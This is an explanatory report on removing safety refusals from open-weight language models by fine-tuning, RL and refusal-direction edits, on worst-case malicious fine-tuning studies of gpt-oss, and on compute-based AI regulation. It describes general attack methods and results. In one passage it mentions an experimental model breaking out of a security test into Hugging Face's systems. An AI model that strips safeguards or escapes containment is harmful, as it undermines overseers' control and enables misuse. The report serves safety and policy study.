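# Fine-tuning open-weight AI models for harm, and what limits on frontier developers can control

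## Open weights, further training and computing power

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, such as Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it only through an interface like a chatbot. Developers usually train their models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Anyone who has a model's parameters can train it further, which can undo these refusals and may also give the model harmful skills it did not have before. Governments have looked for ways to control AI by limiting the computing power that the largest models need or by placing duties on the few companies that build them. Experts disagree about whether such measures can work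 while capable models are freely available.

### What the weights are, and what publishing them gives up

Today's language models are neural networks, made of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with a target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over a vast body of text. The weights, which number in the hundreds of billions in a large model, store what the model has learned. The software that runs the model is comparatively short and widely available, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run it.

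Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and code. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include both along with the weights. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence, while Meta's Llama licence comes with an acceptable use policy. Lambert notes that courts have yet to test many of these licence terms, and a licence offers little protection against someone who already intends to break the law.

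The company behind a closed model can try to stop misuse by filtering requests and answers, checking who its customers are, monitoring how they use the model and cutting off those who break the rules. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain why such controls give no reliable assurance once the weights are public. Users can leave out any filters the developer ships with the weights, and the developer never sees their requests because the model runs on someone else's machine.

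Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported in August 2026 that the Chinese developer Z.ai had protected GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking skills, by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Only the training is built into the weights, so anyone who downloads them can run the model without the screening and monitoring.

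Developers also cannot recall a model's weights once they are published. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which the company could not have recalled and which had over three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. A hosting site can take a model down, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, consider that a significant barrier to casual misusers. It does not stop a motivated person who can find a copy elsewhere.

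It is harder to find out how people use open models than closed ones, whose providers can consult their own logs. Aaj TV's *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* describes a study of open-model use in which two cybersecurity companies, SentinelOne and Censys, spent 293 days examining thousands of installations.

### What openness gives in return

Privacy is one of the clearest benefits of open weights. A hospital that uses a closed model must send its data to the provider. It must also trust the provider not to misuse that data, as ekr (2026) points out in a draft on AI security policy. With an open-weight model, the hospital can keep its records on its own machines and adapt the model to its needs. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of medical note-taking and of minority languages that large providers serve poorly. They stress that groups without hundreds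 of millions of dollars could not build such systems from scratch.

Open weights also help researchers, including safety researchers, by letting them examine the inside of a model, which a closed interface does not allow. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* adds that openness lets many more people probe a model for flaws and makes the market less concentrated.

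In July 2026, 32 companies and industry organisations issued a joint statement whose main themes were competition and independence from any one supplier. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with OpenAI, whose strongest models are closed. The signatories conceded "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but opposed a ban, partly because defenders need models as capable as those that attackers use. An incident that summer supports their argument about defenders. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* how an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of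 the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model.

Few participants in the debate want to ban all open-weight models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and says that Anthropic, the company he leads, has never advocated a ban. The disagreement is about models that have dangerous capabilities or could acquire them.

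### How a model learns, before and after release

A model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues report that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a model with broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. All later training is called post-training. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, uses the same techniques with far less computation.

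In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Let π(y | x; θ) be the probability that a model with weights θ gives the answer y to the request x. The trainer collects requests, writes or obtains a good answer y* for each, and adjusts θ to maximise the average of log π(y* | x; θ). Refusal training often works this way, with polite refusals as the good answers to harmful requests. If the example answers come from a stronger model, this is called distillation. Bengio and colleagues observe that distillation cannot by itself advance beyond the best existing models, since it needs one as a teacher, but that it can spread their abilities quickly.

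Low-rank adapters make fine-tuning cheaper. The weights of a layer form a matrix W, a large table of numbers. The trainer leaves W unchanged and learns a correction BA, so that the layer calculates with W + BA, where B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. Suppose W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. If B has 10 columns and A has 10 rows (a "rank" of 10), the trainer adjusts only 20,000 numbers, or 2% as many. The result is a small file that people can share separately from the model.

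Reinforcement learning (RL) dispenses with example answers. The model makes attempts, a scoring rule R gives each attempt a number, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Formally, the trainer looks for the weights that maximise the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with the task x drawn from a set of tasks and the attempt y drawn from π(y | x; θ).

The good answer y* has disappeared from the formula. All that remains is the model's own attempt and its score.

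Take the task of writing a program that returns the median of a list of numbers. The trainer supplies a few unit tests, which are small automatic checks: for the list 3, 1, 2 the program must return 2, and for 4, 1, 3, 2 it must return 2.5. The model writes eight programs. Two pass every test and score 1; the other six forget to sort the list or mishandle lists of even length, and score 0. The average reward is 0.25. To raise it, the algorithm uses the identity

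∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) ∇log π(y | x; θ)],

in which ∇ marks the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. Each attempt pulls the weights towards making itself more likely, with a force proportional to its score. The score enters only as a multiplier, so the algorithm never needs to know why a program passed. Nobody had to write a correct median program either; the trainer only had to recognise one.

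If all eight programs fail, every score is 0 and the formula gives no direction, so the model learns nothing from that task. This means RL builds on abilities that a model already shows at least occasionally. RL also rewards a program that merely memorises the test lists as much as one that solves the task. Developers therefore rely on RL most where a computer can verify the result, as in mathematics and programming. Scores are slow and expensive to get where judging an attempt takes an expert or a laboratory.

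Whatever the method, training on one task can change a model's behaviour or skill in another, an effect known as transfer.

### A model that stops refusing and a model that can do more

People who fine-tune a model for harm may want it to stop refusing requests, or they may want it to do more than the original could. Anti-refusal training serves the first aim by undoing refusal training, without trying to add any skill. Training for the second aim might, for example, produce a model that finds software flaws the original would have missed even if it hadn't refused to look for them.

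The first aim requires much less. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. Refusal training comes afterwards and changes what the model does with that knowledge, but may leave the knowledge in place. They count thousands of open-weight language models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular models they tested. The tamper resistance of a safeguard in the weights is how much training it withstands before it fails. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so designers can only aim to make removing it burdensome.

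To add capability, the trainer must supply something the model lacks: expert examples, a stronger teacher or a good scoring rule. Legitimate developers do add capability through further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories fine-tuning their open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks. But a company with a large research staff did that work, and its success does not show what a small group with a rented computer could achieve.

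Evaluators can easily confuse the two aims in an experiment. Suppose a model answers 5% of a set of dangerous questions correctly before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards. Fine-tuning may have taught it a great deal, or it may already have been able to answer but refused. To tell which, an evaluator has to compare the fine-tuned model with a version that has lost its refusals and gained nothing else. Elicitation means drawing out ability that a model already has, through training, tools or repeated attempts. Malicious fine-tuning is when evaluators fine-tune a model for maximum harmful capability to estimate the worst case, and the result may mix elicited ability with new skill.

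### Computing power as a handle

FLOP is short for floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer carries out. A model's training compute is the number of these operations used to train it. (FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip.) A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Supervised fine-tuning of the same model on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth as much. RL takes more compute than this comparison suggests, because the model must also generate all its attempts.

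Governments had practical reasons to regulate AI by training compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will do. Large amounts of compute also require chips and data centres, which officials can count and whose sale they can restrict. Leading models are so expensive to train that the rules affect only a few rich companies. Several laws therefore impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP).

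The compute figure reflects pretraining much better than later stages. Bengio and colleagues find that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time to answer. They add that distillation and training across many sites have made some projects less dependent on large central facilities.

### The argument for control at the source

The case for concentrating on compute and on the leading developers, the few companies whose closed models are the most capable at a given time, can take the form of three premises and a conclusion:

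1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in the models of a few leading developers, because reaching them takes training compute that hardly anyone else can afford.
2. Governments can restrain these developers and can keep others from buying enough chips to join them.
3. People whom the restraints do not reach have no cheaper way to comparable capabilities.

Conclusion: by limiting compute and restraining the leading developers, governments can control the risk.

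There is decent evidence that closed models reach a given level of hacking ability before open-weight ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release in June 2026, but was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. The lead is short, though. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models take four to seven months to match closed ones on such tasks. By August, according to figures from its developer, Z.ai, GLM-5.3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of finding known security flaws, though not on a harder test of exploiting them.

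Whether governments can restrain the relevant companies depends partly on which ones they try to reach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* that Amodei favours export controls on chips, action against distillation and mandatory safety testing. The first two target lagging developers as well as leading ones. By contrast, the US government's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, which MacCarthy (2026) criticises in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

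Open weights most directly threaten the premise that no one can get a capable model with far less computation. The developer has already used the 10²⁴ or more operations that pretraining took, so someone who downloads the model needs only enough computation for further training, far below any threshold that a law could sensibly set. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, warned that open weights give advanced models to people who could not have developed them. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, argues that when capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious actors elsewhere.

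Although anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, that conclusion holds only if the released models already have the dangerous ability, so that removing refusals is enough, or if modest further training can add it. Otherwise, the compute used to train the original model still limits what an outsider can do, and much of the argument for control at the source still holds.

Its supporters can also make a weaker claim, that restraint can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop an ability from spreading. The capability lag gives those defending against misuse a preparation window, when they can use the new ability to repair software or improve other protections before everyone has it. Supporters can add that a release matters only for its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. But Bengio and colleagues caution that a series of releases, each with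 an acceptable marginal risk, can together cause a large increase in total risk.

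## Experiments that remove a model's refusals

Refusal training may be all that stops people who download a model from using a dangerous ability it already has. Since 2023, researchers have measured how much work it takes to undo this training, and it has always taken little. Newer experiments are better at checking whether the model is still useful afterwards, which matters because a model that answers every request badly is not much of a threat.

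### Early results, from 2023

The first experiments used chat models that are now far out of date. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the main experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights, for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues got a similar result with roughly a hundred training examples. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data weakened refusals, so a business could accidentally damage a model's safeguards while adapting it to its own needs.

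Closed models had the same weakness wherever their developers let customers fine-tune them. Zhan and colleagues removed protections from GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But OpenAI could screen the training data that customers submit, or close the service.

These teams used different models, methods and measures, which made their results hard to compare. A single failed attempt also proved little, since other training settings might have worked.

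### Twenty-one models under the same tests

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. These are the tests the University of Waterloo publicised. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights. Some were base models, which have only been pretrained. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against tampering.

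Two of the nine kinds train the model on harmless text, to imitate a customer who weakens refusals by accident. Two more train it openly on harmful examples, one by adjusting all the weights and the other by using low-rank adapters. Another uses harmful examples in French. Three are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful examples with the sort of manipulative framing people use to trick chatbots. The last interferes with the model's internal representation of a request without changing the weights.

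For each model and each kind of training, a program made 40 attempts with different settings, using the results of earlier attempts to choose later settings. This imitates an attacker who keeps trying, and it still takes little compute. A rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight per token. By that estimate, all 40 attempts on a model with 8 billion weights take less than 10²⁰ operations in total, while pretraining a large model takes 10²⁴ or more.

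The team scored each attempt for safety and for usefulness. The safety score came from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader that gives 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. The usefulness score came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. Let H(s) be the average harmfulness score after training with settings s, U(s) the usefulness score, and U₀ the usefulness score before tampering. Hossain and colleagues report the result of this search:

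maximise H(s), subject to U(s) ≥ 0.9 U₀.

An attempt counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score. This excludes some models that rarely refuse but can offer little help. When the team dropped the condition, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful had fallen from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing among ten options gives about 10%.

With the condition in place, each of the 21 models still scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one kind of tampering. The highest scores for the unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion weights were between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most severe attack overall, averaging 0.84 and producing the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. Plain training on harmful examples averaged 0.82 with all the weights and 0.81 with adapters, so an attacker loses very little by choosing the simplest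 method. Training on harmless data did less damage, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct still averaged 0.35 after it, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering.

Some of the models had weak safeguards to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering, so its rise to 0.90 is weaker evidence that safeguards are fragile than the headline result suggests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a better test because Meta gave it substantial safety training. The researchers read its answers to ten requests themselves and found that it refused three before adapter training and answered all ten directly afterwards. A direct answer can still be harmless, and ten is a small sample, but these results are consistent with the automatic scores.

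The hardened models mostly did no better than the original under malicious tampering. One of the five lowered the worst score by 0.12, but hardening had already cut its MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to about 18% before any attack. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that methods involving no fine-tuning also get past such defences.

### Reinforcement learning as a way to remove refusals

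All the training in TamperBench was supervised, so the attacker had to supply example answers. OpenAI used RL instead when it tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before release. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes adding a stage of RL to a near-final version of the model, which rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%. With only mild adjustment of the training settings, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.

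The paper uses this anti-refusal training as a first step before trying to raise the model's dangerous capabilities. It reports how the resulting version scored on later tests, but gives no exact refusal rate. OpenAI also had advantages that an outsider lacks, including the software it originally used to train the model. The result shows that someone can remove a fairly large model's refusals without spoiling the model, but not how much it would cost an outsider to do so.

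Microsoft researchers have shown that RL can also weaken refusals in many smaller models. In *GRP-Obliteration*, Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026) applied it to 15 models from six families, with 7 to 20 billion weights. Training on a single request for a comparatively mild kind of harm weakened refusals of quite different requests. On a benchmark with 44 categories of harm, gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, gave harmful answers to 13% of requests before training and 93% afterwards. The 15 models typically stayed within a few percent of their original usefulness scores.

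Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared RL directly with supervised fine-tuning in *TokenBuncher*. They trained three models with 3 to 8 billion weights, using the same two chips and roughly the same amount of time for each method. In supervised fine-tuning, the models learned to imitate harmful answers from an existing dataset. In RL, they received only the requests, and a small model scored how harmful their answers were. Supervised fine-tuning is sensitive to how much each training step changes the weights, so the team tried three settings for the size of that change.

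The difference is clearest in their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first column of figures is the share of StrongREJECT requests that drew a harmful answer, as graded by a separate model. GSM8K tests school mathematics, and WMDP-evil is a set of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that the team reworded to make the questioner's bad intentions explicit.

| Version of the model | Harmful answers | GSM8K | WMDP-evil |
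|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 89% | 15% |
| Supervised, weakest | 30% | 88% | 30% |
| Supervised, middle | 66% | 33% | 52% |
| Supervised, strongest | 68% | 49% | 12% |
| RL | 79% | 89% | 65% |

Supervised fine-tuning either left many refusals in place or ruined the model's ability to do mathematics. RL removed more refusals than any of the supervised versions and left that ability intact. The results for the other two models were similar.

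Part of the explanation is that RL reinforces answers the model has produced itself, while supervised fine-tuning pulls it towards text that somebody else wrote. Both Feng's team and the Microsoft team also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. In simplified form, they maximised

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)] − β D(θ, θ₀),

where R is the score for complying, D measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the original with weights θ₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. Training then favours the smallest change that earns the reward. If the model already knows how to answer, the smallest change is to stop refusing.

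RL is also more practical because it uses a scorer instead of a set of good answers to harmful requests. Assembling those answers takes real effort, as Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) note in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, even though their fine-tuning took about ten minutes on one chip for a model with 8 billion weights. In anti-refusal training, the scorer only has to recognise that the model has complied, whether or not the answer is right, and an ordinary language model can do that. This kind of scorer isn't enough for someone who wants to teach a model new skills in biology, because the reward then has to depend on correctness.

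Feng and colleagues probably overstate how badly supervised fine-tuning does, because they tried only three strengths and one set of answers. TamperBench searched much more widely and, for every model, found supervised runs that removed most refusals while staying within its limit on lost usefulness. That limit may be too loose. In one of Feng's supervised runs, Ministral-8B lost only about a tenth of its MMLU-Pro score, but its score on MATH, a harder mathematics test, fell from 52% to 26%. A model could therefore come close to satisfying TamperBench's limit after losing half its ability at multi-step problems. Together, the two studies suggest that either method removes refusals and that RL does so with less searching and less damage.

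Much of the increase on WMDP-evil after RL, from 15% to 65%, is probably knowledge that the original model already had but refused to give. Feng and colleagues wrote the questions to sound malicious, and a model that refuses a question gets it wrong. They interpret the increase as a sign that RL makes a model better at complex harmful tasks. Testing the original model on the same questions in neutral wording would help to separate new skill from knowledge it already had. The supervised versions aren't a reliable baseline for this, because training had badly damaged some of them.

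### Why refusals are shallow

A model gives a correct answer to a harmful request only if it complies and also knows the answer. The probability of this is

P(correct answer) = P(complies) × P(correct | complies).

Refusal training makes a model comply with fewer dangerous requests but has little effect on how accurate its answers are when it does comply. Suppose a model complies with 10% of dangerous requests and is right 40% of the time when it does. It then answers 4% of all dangerous requests correctly. Anti-refusal training that raises compliance to 100% would raise this to 40% without teaching the model anything new. Casper and colleagues point to evidence that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, which helps explain why developers train models to withhold dangerous knowledge instead of trying to erase it.

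Refusal also seems to depend on a simple mechanism, which helps attackers. Each layer of a model represents the text it is processing as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi and colleagues found that refusals depend on how far these arrows point in one direction. When they removed that part of the arrow, the model stopped refusing, and when they added to it, the model refused more. An attacker can remove refusals this way without training the model or writing any harmful answers. The Microsoft team compared their RL method with published models altered in this way. Their method did better on average when both compliance and usefulness were counted, but the direct edit also removed most refusals on several benchmarks.

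A shared mechanism would explain why narrow training has such broad effects. If every refusal depends on the same internal signal, training that suppresses the signal for one kind of request will suppress it for the others, as happened with gpt-oss-20b after training on a single request. The signal doesn't seem to depend on language. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that models use the same refusal direction in different languages. In TamperBench, harmful training in French raised average scores on StrongREJECT, whose requests are in English, to 0.76.

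The mechanism can't be quite that simple in every model. One hardened version of Llama in TamperBench still refused 38% of harmful requests after malicious tampering, compared with 10% for the ordinary version. So developers can make refusals somewhat harder to remove, although that model also lost much of its general ability.

### What a compliant model can actually do

Anti-refusal training only makes a model more willing to answer, so a model whose answers would have been right 3% of the time can't do better than 3%. In TamperBench, for example, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.76 for harmfulness on average after malicious tampering, and the base version of Qwen3-8B scored 0.84. The smaller model scored lower mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. The two models refused almost equally often, 12% and 10% of the time.

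In OpenAI's tests, whether refusals or lack of skill held the model back depended on the field. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, so the score didn't measure its knowledge. It never refused the company's cybersecurity tests, and its failures there came from lack of skill. Removing refusals could therefore uncover hidden ability on the biology questions but not on the cybersecurity tests.

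The safety scores in these experiments also don't directly measure how dangerous a model is. StrongREJECT's grader gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, but convincing instructions may not work. Feng and colleagues used a second grader that also considered whether an answer was realistic and useful, but this grader was another language model, and no one tested the instructions. Results can also vary widely between benchmarks. In the Microsoft study, after a direct edit to its refusal mechanism, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 98% of the requests on one benchmark but only 18% on StrongREJECT.

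The usefulness scores have a similar limitation. Hossain and colleagues compared several tests across 48 combinations of model and attack, and found that changes in scores on MMLU-Pro, a general test, were unrelated to changes in scores on LAB-Bench, which tests practical skills in biology research. A tampered model that keeps its general score may or may not have kept the skills that would matter for a biological weapon.

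Nearly all the detailed figures come from models with at most 20 billion weights, which are much less capable than the strongest open-weight models. In the few tests on larger models, size did not appear to protect refusals. In a shorter search, Hossain and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B-Instruct on harmful examples and reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and the two Qwen models scored about the same under jailbreak-tuning. If this holds for still larger models, their refusals will be about as easy to remove, and the people who remove them will have a more capable model.

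## Experiments that train a model for greater harmful capability

Anti-refusal training can only unlock abilities that a model already has. An attacker with money and expertise might also train the model on dangerous tasks until it gets better at them. Few teams have published such experiments. The most thorough comes from OpenAI, which found substantial gains in biology and almost none in cybersecurity.

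### The attacker OpenAI imagined

OpenAI published a study of the worst that someone could do with gpt-oss-120b when it released the model in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues trained away the model's refusals, then used malicious fine-tuning to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out self-improving AI, a third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area and that a little more training was unlikely to change that.

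The team simulated an attacker with technical skill, good RL software, the means to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute. Such an attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can train a finished one much further. Few criminals fit that description, though a government agency might.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, the company's internal safety rules. Under the framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged its closed model o3 to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, so a result below o3's was reassuring. It already treated another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The team also compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3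 Thinking.

### Biology

The biology training used reinforcement learning and gave the model a web browser. The team then ran four main tests. OpenAI's write-up gives the experts' scores on three of them and describes how the fine-tuned model compared with competing models.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Worse | Within the noise of all three |
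| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why unpublished procedures failed | Not stated | Worse | Clearly better |

The fine-tuned model outscored the experts on Gryphon Free Response, but the released model had scored zero there because it refused to answer, so much of the gain came from removing refusals. The other three tests ask questions that are harmless in themselves, and the released model seldom refused them, so removing refusals explains little of any improvement on those tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to anti-refusal training and the browser. A browser lets a model look up more without necessarily adding to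 what it knows, and an attacker can attach one to any open-weight model.

The model remained worst at debugging laboratory procedures. The team had given it extra training in this area because early experiments showed that it trailed experts furthest there, but it still fell short of them. On the Tacit Knowledge test, the team had many copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer, but this extra computing didn't raise scores.

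SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. All eight tests consist of written questions, so they can't show whether a novice with the model's help would succeed in a laboratory, where much can go wrong that the questions don't cover.

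### Cybersecurity

Cybersecurity looked more promising for RL, because a computer can check whether an attack has worked. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must find hidden text, often by breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program. They held back professional-level exercises for the final test. Scores on those rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3.

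The team also tested the models on five cyber ranges, simulated networks where an attacker must chain several steps into a complete operation. OpenAI rated four as easy and one as medium, and expected a human professional to solve them all. Without hints, every model scored 0%.

Removing refusals and training with a browser had helped in biology but were of little use here. The model already didn't refuse. Even after training with the browser, it didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time.

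Wallace and colleagues blame most of the failures on gpt-oss's weak general skills at agent work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself using tools. It wasted time on slow commands, struggled with its tools and dropped promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on agent work, so the team wasn't surprised that a few hundred hacking exercises added little. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, and having gpt-oss choose among several possible next steps. Neither improved results by more than four percentage points.

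Training can work much better on a narrow target. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, raised a small open-weight model's success at turning an ordinary Linux account into full control of the machine from 41% to 93%, for about $121 of computing. But DeepSeek V4 Flash, a much larger open-weight model, reached 99% without that training, so the gain was comparable skill in a model that fits on one consumer graphics card.

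### Trying again until something works

An attacker whose model usually fails can run it many times. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To estimate how far repetition could take gpt-oss on the professional exercises, Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α describes how much the attempts have in common. When α is 1, they are independent, like rolls of a die. With a smaller α, a new attempt is more likely to repeat earlier mistakes, so it adds less. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each exercise to reach 75%.

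A made-up example shows how much α matters. Suppose a single attempt succeeds 20% of the time. If attempts were independent, seven would be enough to pass 75%. For it to take 367 attempts, α has to be about 0.31. At that value, 12 attempts reach 38% and 100 attempts reach 61%, so most of the computing goes on the last few exercises.

Whether an attacker can make hundreds of attempts depends mostly on where the failures happen. Someone looking for flaws in open-source software can work on a private copy, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time. At a dollar each, 367 attempts would be cheap for a criminal group, let alone a government. On a victim's live network, any failure may set off an alarm, and the OpenAI team thinks the need for so many attempts would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

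The estimate is rough because it extends a curve well beyond the data. Also, pass@k approaches 100% under the formula as k grows, which would be wrong if there are some exercises the model can't solve in any number of attempts.

### How much the OpenAI result can support

The study may understate what a determined attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues point out that their training data was small and patchy, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model only a browser or a terminal, although other researchers have got better results by splitting a task among several copies of a model. They also did no further pretraining, which might matter more in biology, where many harmful abilities depend on knowledge and where OpenAI had filtered the original training data.

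Their comparison with other open-weight models is biased in the opposite direction. They fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but tested DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 largely as released, because they couldn't fine-tune every rival the same way. Doing so might have raised those models' scores too, so gpt-oss may have added even less to what was already available than they measured.

A version of the paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, draws a slightly stronger conclusion than the 2025 original. The original abstract said the results had contributed to the decision to release the model. The later abstract says the results led the team to believe that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

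That judgement was based on comparing a model from August 2025 with other models from that summer. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, particularly at hacking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to write, calls such tests a necessary step before release, but no comparable test of a stronger 2026 model appears to be public.

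The cybersecurity result is probably the most outdated. It depended on gpt-oss being a poor agent, and developers have spent the past year improving their models as agents for ordinary commercial reasons. A newer model that manages its time and tools well might gain more from training on hacking exercises, or might be dangerous enough without it.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

To predict what malicious fine-tuning would do to a newer model, it helps to know whether RL can give a model abilities it lacked or only makes existing ones more reliable. Researchers disagree about this, and most of their evidence comes from mathematics and programming.

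To test whether reinforcement learning (RL) gives a model new abilities, researchers usually compare pass@1, which measures reliability, with pass@k for a large k, which approximates the full range of problems the model can solve. Suppose a model writes eight programs and two of them work. Its pass@1 is 25%. Its pass@4, the chance that at least one of four programs picked from those eight works, is 1 − C(6,4)/C(8,4), or 79%, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If RL raises pass@1 but doesn't change pass@k at large k, the model has become more reliable at problems it could already solve.

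Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with RL did better than the originals with one attempt per problem, but the originals overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. In one run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. Training had made successful approaches more common, but the model had lost some rarer ones that also worked.

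Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the original models' success. Yue and colleagues read one original model's solutions to 25 school mathematics problems that it got right less than 5% of the time, and found at least one properly reasoned solution to 24 of them. The pattern also held in programming, where it's nearly impossible to pass all the tests by guessing.

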